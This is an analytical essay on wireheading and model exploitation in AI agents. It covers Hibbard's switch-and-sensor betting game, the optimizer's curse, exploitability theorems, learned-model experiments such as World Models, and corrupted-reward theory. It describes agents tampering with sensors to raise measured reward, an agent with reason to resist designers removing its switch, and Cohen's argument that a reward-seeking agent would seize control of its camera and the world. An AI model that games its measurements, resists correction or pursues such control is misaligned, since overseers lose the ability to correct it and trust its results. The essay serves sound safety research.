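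An agent that adopts the rival model and keeps the switch on will not discover its mistake. Both models predict that the sensor will show "true", and it does. The agent cannot learn of the mistake from lost bets either, because in Hibbard's design nobody tells it which bets it has won. It uses its model to calculate its utility, so it calculates a utility of 1 at every step even though it wins only half the time.

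The threshold of 0.75 applies to an agent that must either keep the switch on for good or never use it. If the agent can also use the switch for one step at a time, it has another option:

| What the agent does | Value under the true model | Value under the rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses the switch | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Uses it only on the step when the coin sets s | 0.75 | 1 |
| Keeps it on all the time | 0.5 | 1 |

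Under the true model, brief use makes the agent miss one look at the sensor in every four steps, so it has to guess two bets out of four instead of one. Under the rival, brief use is as good as keeping the switch on, because s keeps the chosen value until the next toss. An averaging agent therefore prefers brief use to constant use whenever it has any doubt about the rival. It begins to use the switch when the rival's probability is 0.5 instead of 0.75, or lower still if it values the experiment for its information. But it also turns the switch off again, which gives it an even chance of seeing a reading that refutes the rival. The single-model agent has no doubt about the rival, so it rates the last two rows equally and has no reason to turn the switch off.

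### Is a mistaken agent wireheading?

An agent that holds the rival model believes that it is making s true. Two nurses who each have to bring down a patient's temperature might both hold the thermometer under a cold tap. One knows that the patient still has a fever but wants a good chart. The other, like the agent, thinks that cooling the thermometer cools the patient. In both cases, the chart shows a lower temperature while the patient still has a fever.

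Some definitions of wireheading depend only on what an agent does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* counts an agent as tampering if it changes the relationship between the facts that matter to the task and the input to its reward function beyond the intended range. The agent's beliefs about the change don't matter under this definition, so both nurses would be tampering.

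Majha and colleagues are harder to classify. They are mainly interested in "intentional" cases, in which exploiting the design is the rational choice for the agent, but they base their formal definition on behaviour because that is what they ultimately care about. They call an agent vulnerable to wireheading if its available policies differ from those of an agent that cannot affect its own internal parts. This definition covers an agent that tampers by mistake, but they admit that it may also cover some welcome behaviour, such as improving how the agent collects observations.

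Other definitions depend on the agent's reasons. In the discussion of *clarifying wireheading terminology*, one commenter says that in classical wireheading, the AI sees that interfering with the reward signal would increase it and decides to interfere for that reason. Only the nurse who wants a good chart reasons this way.

If wireheading means raising one's measured success by interfering with the measurement, then the mistaken agent does wirehead. Its measured success is the utility it calculates from its model, and using the switch raises this from 0.875 to 1 without improving its bets. But deliberate and mistaken wireheading have different causes. A deliberate wireheader, more like the rat with the lever, gets what its utility function rewards and would carry on even if it knew everything about the switch. A mistaken one, more like the man with the pistol, gets 0.5 when honest betting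 would have earned it 0.875, and it would stop if it knew the truth. The agent's error also hides the evidence against itself, while the man's is revealed by the gunshot.

Deliberate wireheading and mistaken tampering also need different remedies. Hibbard's utility function removes the motive for deliberate wireheading, but an agent that tampers by mistake may already have that utility function. The theorem that a utility agent gains nothing from tampering does not rule out such mistakes, because an agent that believes the rival model expects the switch to change the world outside the sensor. Only evidence about the switch, or a better way of learning from that evidence, would correct that belief.

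A mistaken agent that still has some doubt would value such evidence. Suppose it must choose between keeping the switch on and never using it, and gives the rival a probability of 0.8. Keeping the switch on then has an expected utility of 0.9. If the agent could first learn which model is true, its expected utility would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.975, so the information is worth 0.075 per step. An agent that trusts only its most probable model would assign the same information zero value, as a deliberate wireheader would. The same agent would also expect to lose 0.125 per step if its designers took the switch away, which gives it a reason to resist them even though they would be correcting its mistake.

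## Why does planning tend to find a model's errors?

The rival model of the switch was dangerous because it made tampering look better than it was. If the error had made tampering look worse, the agent would have left the switch alone and lost nothing. An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted value will act on errors that make a plan look good, and most other errors won't affect what it does.

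*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a learned model of a maze in which one route passes through a solid wall. That route reaches the goal in 3 steps instead of 7, so a planner looking for the shortest route will choose it. Preferring a plan because the model overrates it is called model exploitation. If the model instead had a wall where the real maze has a gap, the planner would at worst take a detour. A false gap in a distant corner of the maze would make no difference.

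### The optimizer's curse

An agent that plans with a model tends to overrate the option it picks, even when the model's errors follow no pattern. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, an agent compares three options that are all worth 0. Its estimate of each is off by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so no single estimate is biased. But the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average, so it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, to 1.54 with 10 options, 2.51 with 100, and 3.24 with 1,000.

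The effect shrinks when the true values lie further apart, because the best option then usually wins on merit. (Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected the numbers they had given for this, but the trend held.)

Most agents know some kinds of plan much better than others, and a plan with a noisy estimate is more likely to rank first by luck. In the betting game with the coin, honest play earns 0.875 per step and constant tampering earns 0.5. Suppose the agent knows the value of honest play exactly, but its estimates for tampering plans have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each tampering plan then has a 3% chance of looking better than honest play, and if the agent considers 50 such plans with independent errors, the chance that at least one looks better is 79%. Real errors are rarely that independent. For example, 50 plans that use the same switch all depend on the same belief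 about it, so the number of separate errors matters more than the number of plans.

The curse affects agents that take their estimates at face value. A Bayesian agent discounts each estimate according to how unreliable it is. For example, if the true values and the errors both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its best guess at each true value is half the estimate, and it will not be disappointed on average. An agent that averages over all candidate models applies this discount automatically if its prior is right. Hibbard's agent does not, because it uses only its most probable model.

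### When two models rank policies in opposite orders

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by comparing policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A transition model is the part of an environment model that gives the probability of each next state after an action. Let J_T(π) be the total discounted reward that policy π would earn on average if transition model T were true. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

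J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Both comparisons use the same reward function. If T is the real environment and T′ is the agent's model, the agent prefers π′ even though π would get more reward. The two models of the switch fit this definition, since leaving the switch off is better than keeping it on under the true model but worse under the rival model.

The paper's main result is that, except in two harmless cases, any pair of transition models is exploitable on every set of policies that contains an open set. The exceptions are pairs in which either model is trivial, meaning every policy has the same value under it, and pairs that are equivalent, meaning both models rank all policies in the same order. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and all policies that differ from it only by small changes in the action probabilities.

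In the proof, if some such small change raises a policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other, the models rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders, so they are exploitable. Otherwise, the two values rise and fall together throughout the open set. In a finite environment, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. The two models therefore rank all policies in the same order, which makes them equivalent.

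The result still holds when the agent is restricted to good policies, because it applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best one. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies. It does not cover an agent that chooses from a finite list of policies, since such a list contains no open set. For finite lists, the paper finds no general condition under which two models that rank policies differently are sure to avoid a reversal.

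In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same way, but with two reward functions in one environment instead of two transition models for one task. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. The proof keeps the true transition model and defines a new reward function, in which the reward for each state and action depends on how much more often π′ leads there than π does. Under this reward function, π′ ranks above π, as it did under the wrong model. Not every case of reward hacking can be turned into model exploitation. For instance, if rewards depend only on which button the agent presses, two reward functions can rank the buttons differently, but no error about the next state can change the ranking of policies that each press a single button every time.

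In the game with the switch, an agent that values s and believes the rival model gives every plan exactly the same value as an agent that values the sensor reading and believes the true model. Hibbard's remedy corrects what the agent values, but if the agent's model has this one error about the switch, the agent ranks plans as it did before the remedy.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title may suggest. It shows that a reversed pair of policies exists, but their values may differ only slightly, and an agent looking for the best policy may choose neither. Most reversals also have nothing to do with wireheading, such as when a robot takes the slower of two corridors. The theorem covers only finite environments in which the agent observes the whole state, whereas sensor tampering matters because the agent cannot see the state directly. A partly observed environment can be rewritten as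 one whose states are the agent's beliefs, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

### How far ahead can an agent safely plan?

The paper also defines ε-exploitation, which counts a reversal only if the gap between the two policies is larger than ε under both models. Whether such a reversal is possible depends on how wrong the model is and how far ahead the agent plans.

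The effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent's discounted total reward. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, h is also the largest discounted total the agent can earn.

For each state and action, the two models assign probabilities to the possible next states. The paper measures the model's error by δ, the largest share of the total probability that they place differently for any state and action. δ is 0 if the models are identical and 1 if they disagree completely about the result of even one action.

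The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much the value of a single policy can differ between two models. When the models agree about rewards, the original limit is

δ · h(h − 1)

For a horizon of 100 and a δ of 0.1, this gives 990, which is useless because no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the old proof adds a new error at every step, even for probability that has already gone astray. They track the share of probability on which the two models still agree, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps. This gives a lower limit,

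B = δ · h(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1))

which is about 91 in the same example. They also show that an agent that follows the best policy in its model, instead of the best policy in reality, loses at most 2B.

The safe horizon follows from B. Suppose π beats π′ by more than ε under one model and loses to it by more than ε under the other. The models' disagreements about the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε. But each disagreement is at most B, so no such reversal is possible if B is no larger than ε. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives

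H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

An agent whose effective horizon is at most H is safe from reversals larger than ε, where ε is an amount of total reward. Setting ε = 1 means tolerating a mistake as large as the maximum reward for one step. The safe horizon is then 11 steps if δ = 0.01 and 101 steps if δ = 0.0001, so a model that is a hundred times more accurate lets the agent plan only about nine times further ahead.

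This gain is small partly because ε stays at 1. A mistake of 1 is about 9% of a possible total of 11, but only about 1% of a total of 101. If the designer instead accepts mistakes of up to one-eleventh of the possible total in both cases, the more accurate model allows a horizon of 1,001 steps.

An example with two buttons shows that the formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. An agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. One button keeps it there, and the other has a 1% chance of sending it to a state that gives no reward from then on. The two models differ on which button is which. At a horizon of 11, the safe button is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so an agent with the wrong model loses exactly 1.

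In most environments the damage will be smaller than the formula's maximum. The paper works out two exploitable pairs of models at a horizon of 10. Their largest reversals are 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allows up to 8.79 and 8.52. The pair with the smaller reversal has the larger δ (0.81 against 0.64), so δ alone is a poor guide to how much harm an error will do.

δ depends on the worst case, which is a problem when analyzing wireheading. When the switch is on and the agent chooses a value different from s, the true model predicts that s stays the same until the next toss, and the rival predicts that it changes. Their predictions differ completely, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 1 + ε, however accurate the rival is about everything else. A model that correctly predicts 99.99% of what a camera shows may also have a δ of 1 if it is wrong about what happens when the agent covers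 the lens.

### The agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case of model exploitation is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). *World Models* used a scenario from VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

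Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. They trained one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned model and tested it in the real game.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters in the model from shooting. If a fireball started to form, the controller sometimes moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

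They made cheating harder by adding randomness to the model. A setting called the temperature controls how unpredictable the next frame is. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures, with these average scores:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

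A player that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game. Choosing the temperature by the score in the model would have led to 0.10, which produced the worst of the five controllers in the real game. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller did better in the real game than in training.

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never shot, whatever the controller did, so almost any policy scored close to the maximum. The model was nearly trivial in the sense of the 2026 theorem, and the controller had nothing to learn from it. This result is therefore not a clear case of exploitation, though people often cite the table as one. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because the controller had to find particular movements that worked only in the model.

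None of this was wireheading, because the controller did not interfere with its sensors or its score in the real game. Its tricks failed there.

### Newer experiments with learned models

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, applied the same idea to a much larger game, in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers and bases. The policy trained only inside a learned model, while real games provided data for the model and tested the policy. In two early runs, the policy repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then collapsed to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates.

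None of Kieto's measurements inside the model revealed this. During one collapse, the model's reward, deaths and several other internal measures correlated only weakly with real wins, none more strongly than 0.37, while kills and deaths in real games had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to stop fighting because the model gave heroes too much reward for safely gathering experience and the training reward penalized deaths. Avoiding fights therefore scored well in the model but lost real games.

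Kieto then kept retraining the model on the policy's latest games, removed the penalty for deaths, and penalized the policy for moving far from the best version found in real play. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 new games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the game's built-in opponent also won none from that side when it played against itself.

The original model predicted about the right number of fallen towers on its training data, but 1.79 times the real number on the final policy's games. Kieto takes this as a sign that the model was wrong in the policy's favour. However, the final policy had done much of its training in later versions of the model, so the figure shows that the original model failed on unfamiliar play, but not necessarily that the policy had learned to exploit its errors. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies in a learned video model,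 describes the same kind of drift, where a policy's actions move away from those in the model's training data as the policy improves.

A more controlled comparison gives firmer evidence that the errors mattered. Kieto took a policy that won 53% of its games and trained some copies of it in the old model and others in a retrained one, without updating either model. The copies ended at 49% in the old model and 58% in the retrained one. So more practice in the old model brought no improvement and may have done some harm. Each condition had only two runs, and all the results come from one game and one opponent.

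Even after retraining, heroes died less than half as often in the model as in the real game. The policy still took too many risks, losing 3.3 heroes for every one it killed, and its style was similar to that of the policy from before the retraining. Kieto suggests that a policy learns only the parts of a game that its model gets right, but has not yet tested this by improving one part of the model and checking whether the play changes.

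Kieto could detect the collapse by checking who won the real game. Hibbard's agent has no such result to check, so if its policy exploits the model, its calculated utility goes up just as the rewards in Kieto's model did.

Some errors do no harm. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained policies for a robot arm inside video models that predict what its cameras will see. Models trained on human demonstrations often predicted success where the real arm would have failed, for example by missing its grasp. Some policies learned to exploit these false successes with movements that made little sense in reality, yet many of these policies still worked well on the real robot. The paper suggests that the false situations never came up in reality, so what the policies had learned about them had little effect. With longer training, however, some policies did better in the model and worse on the robot.

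That explanation gives little reason to worry less about sensor tampering. The robot arm could not achieve the successes its model wrongly predicted, but an agent that wrongly believes a covered lens means a clean floor can cover the lens at any time.

People who judge a model's predictions can also reward exploitation by accident. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that someone asked which of two predicted routes through a maze is better at the task may choose one that goes through a wall, because it is faster. They propose asking which route looks more physically realistic and using the answers to correct the model. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of moves that the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2% when they were drawn from places where the model was least certain, and to 93.2% when the places were chosen at random. A program that knew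 the true maze supplied the answers, so the result does not show how well people would do. Choosing places where the model is uncertain would also miss mistakes that it makes with confidence.

Some agents show little sign of exploiting their model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on one simulated task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, and found only small differences over 30 test runs. The paper suggests this is probably because the agent plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Replanning helps because each new observation shows where the pendulum really is, so an error in the last plan does not carry over into the next. It would not help in this way if a robot had covered its camera lens, because every new plan would start from the same black image.

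## What evidence can tell an agent that its sensor has changed and the world has not?

A robot that has covered its camera lens sees black whether the floor is clean or dirty. Suppose it is considering two models, one in which covering the lens blinds the camera and one in which covering the lens removes the dirt. Both predict a black image, so the image cannot help the robot choose between them.

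After a history h, Bayes' theorem gives the agent's odds between two models q and q′ as

P(q | h) / P(q′ | h) = [ρ(q) / ρ(q′)] · [P(h | q) / P(h | q′)]

If both models give the agent's observations the same probability at every step, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds however long the history grows. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would distinguish it from the alternatives. Neither of the robot's models is identifiable from this history.

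An agent can sometimes tell whether its sensor or the world has changed by trying a new action. If two models predict the same observations for every action it has taken but different observations for one it hasn't, it can try that action to distinguish them. If they predict the same observations for every action it could ever take, no experiment can distinguish them.

### Letting go of the switch

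In the true model of Hibbard's coin game, the switch changes only the sensor. In the rival model, the switch changes s, the variable that the agent bets on and that the coin sets every fourth step. An agent that keeps the switch on learns nothing about which model is right.

It can find out by letting go at the right time. Suppose the coin has just set s to "true":

| Step | What the agent does | Reading under the true model | Reading under the rival model |
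|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks, with the switch off | true | true |
| 2 | Turns the switch on and chooses "false" | false | false |
| 3 | Turns the switch off | true | false |

One test is enough, because each model rules out the reading that the other predicts at step 3. The agent must choose a value different from the one it saw and release the switch before the coin sets s again. Hibbard's agent waits until the reading changes, which shows that the coin has just been tossed, and then uses the switch for one or two steps. If it used the switch for a third step, the next reading would come from a new toss and would match the chosen value half the time by chance.

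The test also works when the readings are somewhat noisy. If one reading in 100 were wrong at random and the agent were sure of the old value, a single test would shift the odds by a factor of 99. An agent that gave the rival a probability of 80% before the test would give it about 4% afterwards.

Hibbard does not calculate the expected loss from the test, but it follows from the rules of the game. At steps 2 and 3 the agent doesn't know whether s has its old value or the chosen one, so it may lose two bets that it would otherwise have been sure to win. Let p be the probability of the rival, and suppose p is below 0.5. The agent should then bet on the old value, and it expects to lose 2p bets. If the rival is true, the agent can keep the switch on from then on and earn 1 per step instead of 0.875, so the expected gain is 0.125p per step. The total expected gain exceeds the loss when the effective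 horizon is longer than about 16 steps, whatever the value of p.

An agent that plans far ahead will therefore test even a rival model it thinks very unlikely, unless the test has some other drawback, such as wear on the switch. It tests because tampering might really work, and stops when it finds that tampering doesn't. An agent that trusts only its most probable model has no such reason to experiment, so its training utility has to make it try the switch before time M.

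### A rival that no test can refute

The rival lost because it predicted that the chosen value would persist after the agent let go. A more elaborate rival avoids this mistake. In this model the switch does change s, but s springs back when the agent turns the switch off:

m follows the coin

s = c while the switch is on, and s = m while it is off

o = s at all times

This model predicts the same readings as the true one for every sequence of actions. It is the true model with its hidden variable renamed m and one variable added between m and the sensor. If an agent believed this model, it would think it could win every bet on s by keeping the switch on.

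Only its length makes the spring-back model less probable than the true one. If the extra rule takes five more bits (an invented figure), the model starts out 32 times less probable and always remains so. Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable model, so it ignores the spring-back model. An agent that averages over its models gives the spring-back model a probability of about 3%, which is too little to matter unless honest play is hardly better than guessing.

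The two models differ only in which variable represents the state of the world. An agent could therefore predict every reading perfectly and still tamper with its sensor if its utility function referred to s in the longer model.

### When the agent cannot let go

A robot that permanently blocks its lens with paint gets no later view of the floor to compare with earlier ones, so it keeps whatever it already believed about paint. Any evidence has to come from similar tampering that it can undo. If it holds a cloth over the lens and then takes it away, it sees that the dirt is still there. This is evidence against the idea that paint cleans floors only if the robot's models treat paint and cloth alike. A preference for short models helps, because a model with a special rule for paint is longer.

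An action that the robot never tried in training raises the same difficulty even if it is reversible, because the history contains no record of it. Letting go also works badly when the world changes quickly. If the coin set s at every step, the true model would make no definite prediction about the reading after the robot lets go, so the robot could no longer tell from a single test which model is true.

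A second sensor can provide the evidence while the switch stays on. Suppose the betting agent had another sensor that always showed s and that the switch did not affect. When the agent chose a value different from s, the true model would predict that the two sensors disagree, and the rival model would predict that both show the chosen value. One step would be enough to tell the models apart. But if a single action changes both sensors in the same way, the second adds no evidence, and their agreement may look like confirmation of the rival model.

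The test depends on memory as much as on sensors, because it compares a new reading with a record of an old one. If the tampering also erased the record, the agent would see "true" after letting go and could not know that it had seen "true" before.

### The signal or what it stands for

The betting agent has a description of what to value, but an agent that has to learn its goal from a reward signal is also unsure what the goal is. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such an agent can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal is about. If people send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

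Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two models fit everything the agent has seen. In the box model, the reward is the number on the box. In the camera model, it is the number the camera sees. (Cohen calls them the distal and the proximal model.)

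The argument that the agent will end up tampering has six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays one video game after another, 50 times each, and has to work out what earns points in each. He accepts that a program for a narrow task might do well without such reasoning.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has himself designed an agent that violates this premise, and he thinks it could be safe. He expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.
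3. The agent does not start out with an overwhelming preference for the box model. A chess program probably would have one, since "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a story about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess. But an agent whose work requires it to understand cameras and computers can represent the camera model at little extra cost.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent stands to gain. This fails for an agent that cares only about its next five rewards.
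5. If the agent has enough actions available, some plan would probably give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win, so people who try to stop it will probably fail.

Given the first four premises, the agent experiments by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the camera and the box. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box model, so the agent sets out to control what the camera sees. Cohen thinks the best long-term plan would then be to take over the world, so that nobody could ever interfere with the camera.

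Better evidence protects an agent from tampering only if its goal already refers to something beyond the signal. Hibbard's betting agent cares about s, so when it learns from an experiment that the switch does nothing to s, it leaves the switch alone. The same kind of experiment leads Cohen's agent to tamper, because it correctly learns that its reward comes through the camera, and it takes the reward as its evidence of what to pursue.

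One of the interviewers suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the agent has to receive this message somehow, for example through a button that marks a reward as invalid. The camera model then needs only a small change, so that the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. Repeated measures of this kind might make the camera model too complicated for the agent to ever consider, and Cohen would like people to study whether that could work.

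The interviewers also asked why the agent wouldn't edit the memory cell that stores its reward. Cohen thinks it might, but that people would notice and shut it down, so it would still need to gain control over them. This part of the argument depends on the agent having a long planning horizon and on how hard it is to gain that control, and observations about cameras can't settle either point.

Alex Turner and others raise a more basic objection, arguing that a trained agent is not trying to get reward. On this view, training with reward is like breeding from the best of ten dogs, none of which ever learns about the selection. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answers that an agent facing new tasks has to treat some of its observations as evidence about what to do, and that it can interfere with those observations whatever they are called. This is a good answer for agents that work out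 their goals as they go, but it is weaker for an agent whose goal was fixed by the end of training. Cohen's third premise is also most likely to fail for that kind of agent.

### Learning from a corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove how much an agent can learn when its reward signal may be wrong in some states. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees directly. A corruption function C_s turns it into the reward that the agent observes there:

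observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

If the corruption function C could be anything, the robot would have no way to learn what to do. For any possible world, there is a mirror world in which every true reward x is replaced by 1 − x and C changes so that the robot observes the same rewards in both. Suppose it observes 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes cakes (invented figures). If these readings are correct, the shower is better by 0.4. In the mirror world, the shower is worth 0 and baking is worth 0.4, so baking is better by 0.4.

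A robot that always chooses the same activity will lose 0.4 per step in one of the two worlds. If it splits its time equally, it loses 0.2 per step in both, which is the smallest loss it can guarantee. The general theorem has the same factor of one half. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew which world it was in, and every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

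Real sensors do not fail in every conceivable way, so Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier. They assume that the designers can guarantee accurate rewards in some safe states and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. For example, at least half of the risky states must have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

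Even so, a Bayesian agent that tries to maximize true reward, using observed reward only as evidence, can do almost as badly as possible in some sets of possible worlds. Once it has explored every state, one will look best. But the same readings could come from a world in which that state is the worst, the state with the lowest reading is the best, and no other state is corrupt. With n risky states, the agent's regret in that world approaches 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.9 for 10 states.

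This is a worst-case result. An agent with a good prior would do better on average if such swaps were rare. But the Bayesian agent already has the motive that Hibbard wanted, since it seeks the true reward rather than a false one, and it fails because it cannot tell from its observations which states are corrupt.

### Checking one state from another

An ordinary reinforcement learner learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If a shower breaks a robot's reward sensor, the robot's only evidence about the reward of being in the shower comes from the broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. The agent might watch an expert at work, read stories that reflect people's values, or receive an occasional careful evaluation from a person.

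Their smallest example has two states whose rewards are either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt:

| Type of feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | True rewards that remain possible (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 gives 0 | State 2 gives 1 | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 gives 0, state 2 gives 1 | State 1 gives 0, state 2 gives 1 | (0, 1) only |

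With decoupled feedback, a report shared by two states can be false only if both states are corrupt. The agent knows that at least one of them is not, so the report is true.

In larger environments, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of those reports that can be wrong. In the second case, the agent can take a majority vote because the correct reports all agree and outnumber the wrong ones. The Bayesian agent's regret per step then falls to zero in the long run.

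For an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, in which any state is at most 5 steps away on average, the proof's upper limit on the expected learning time is about 21 billion steps. The agent in the proof explores at random, and one that explored more sensibly would learn much faster.

An agent can get this kind of second view simply by turning off Hibbard's switch and comparing what it sees with what it saw when the switch was on. The vote helps less against a photograph taped to a lens. Suppose a robot can stand in n places, with its lens either covered or uncovered. Of these 2n states, the n covered ones may be corrupt, and the vote needs reports from more than 2n states. If all the covered views give the same false report, the vote is a tie.

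The robot doesn't need a vote if it has a safe state, such as a lab where the designers make sure that the lens is clean, and can learn about every other state from there. But it has to be able to get back to the lab with a working camera, so a safe state wouldn't help if the lens were permanently damaged.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the original impossibility result applies again if every state may be corrupt in a consistent way. They think their limit on corruption is plausible for faulty sensors, because these faults depend on where the agent is and not on what it is asking about. But a person who misjudges a certain kind of situation will misjudge it wherever the agent is, so asking from more states will not correct the mistake. Decoupled feedback can also be tampered with. For example, an agent that learns from stories might find a state in which it hears only stories about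 its own greatness.

### Which agents look for the evidence?

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* states that if an observation can affect an agent's utility only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative about something else. For example, a chess player that values the state of the board might wipe its camera lens to see the board more clearly. The rule does not apply to an agent that values the camera reading itself.

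The rule can exclude a bad motive but cannot show that the agent has a good one. It also assumes a correct causal model, which an agent that believes the rival model lacks.

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent wants information for its own sake. In Hibbard's summary, its utility function is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

and it counts only the utility at one future time m. Here ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the programs that fit the history. The agent therefore wants a history that rules out as many programs as possible, weighted by their probability.

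Suppose the agent gives the true model and the rival a probability of 0.5 each, and the coin will not land again before time m. If the agent keeps the switch on, neither model is refuted, ρ(h) stays at 1, and its utility is −1. If it lets go of the switch, the next reading refutes one of the models, and its utility rises to −0.5. It therefore lets go, even if its horizon is so short that the betting agent would not. This fits Ring and Orseau's argument that such an agent will not consistently choose the delusion box, although it may use the box for a while to learn how it works.

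The same utility function can also lead the agent to seek useless information. Hibbard's summary uses deterministic programs, so it represents a random coin with a separate program for each possible sequence of tosses. Watching 20 tosses rules out all but about one in a million of those sequences. The agent could therefore score very well by watching coin tosses, and it would have no reason to clean the floor unless doing so taught it something.

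Hibbard sets this agent aside because its utility function is too specialized for the variety of tasks people will want done. A desire for knowledge would still be useful in his own design, both during the training period and afterward, when a robot may still come across a new way to cover its lens.

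## Which methods of learning a model keep the world apart from the sensor reading?

Even with the right evidence, an agent needs a learning method that gives the world and the sensor reading separate variables. Designers cannot train a model to predict the true state of the world, because the agent has only its observations to learn from. Most methods train a model to predict something else, such as the next camera image, so the model gains a variable for the dirt on the floor only if that variable improves the prediction.

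| Method | What training rewards | When the model gains a separate world variable |
|---|---|---|
| Search for short programs | Predicting readings with a short description | When the variable saves more in prediction errors than it adds in length |
| Neural networks that predict images | Reproducing and predicting readings | When remembering what a blocked sensor used to show improves later predictions |
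| Neural networks that predict reward | Predicting reward and value | When the variable affects future reward |
| Causal learning | Predicting what happens when something changes a variable | When the data include changes to the reading that leave the world alone |

### Short programs

Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal method of prediction in the 1960s, which later became part of AIXI. It predicts the next reading by combining the predictions of every program that fits the readings so far, giving more weight to shorter programs.

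This method learns to predict almost any source. Suppose a process that takes K bits to describe produces an endless sequence of yes-or-no readings. The squared errors in the predicted probabilities, summed over the whole sequence, have an expected total of at most (K ln 2)/2, or about 347 for a process of 1,000 bits. Because the total is finite, the errors have to shrink towards zero.

The guarantee covers only the readings the agent receives. It puts no limit on errors about actions the agent never takes, and it doesn't establish which variable inside a program stands for the floor.

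A world variable therefore has to earn its place. Hibbard's most probable program is the one with the smallest total description length,

|q| − log₂ P(h | q)

which is the length of the program plus the number of bits it takes to correct the program's predictions. In the coin game, a model with no memory of s might treat the reading after each release of the switch as a coin toss, which costs it one bit per release. A model that remembers s predicts those readings exactly but might be 20 bits longer (an invented figure). The two tie after 20 releases, and the model with the memory wins from then on. An agent that never touches the switch never recovers the 20 bits.

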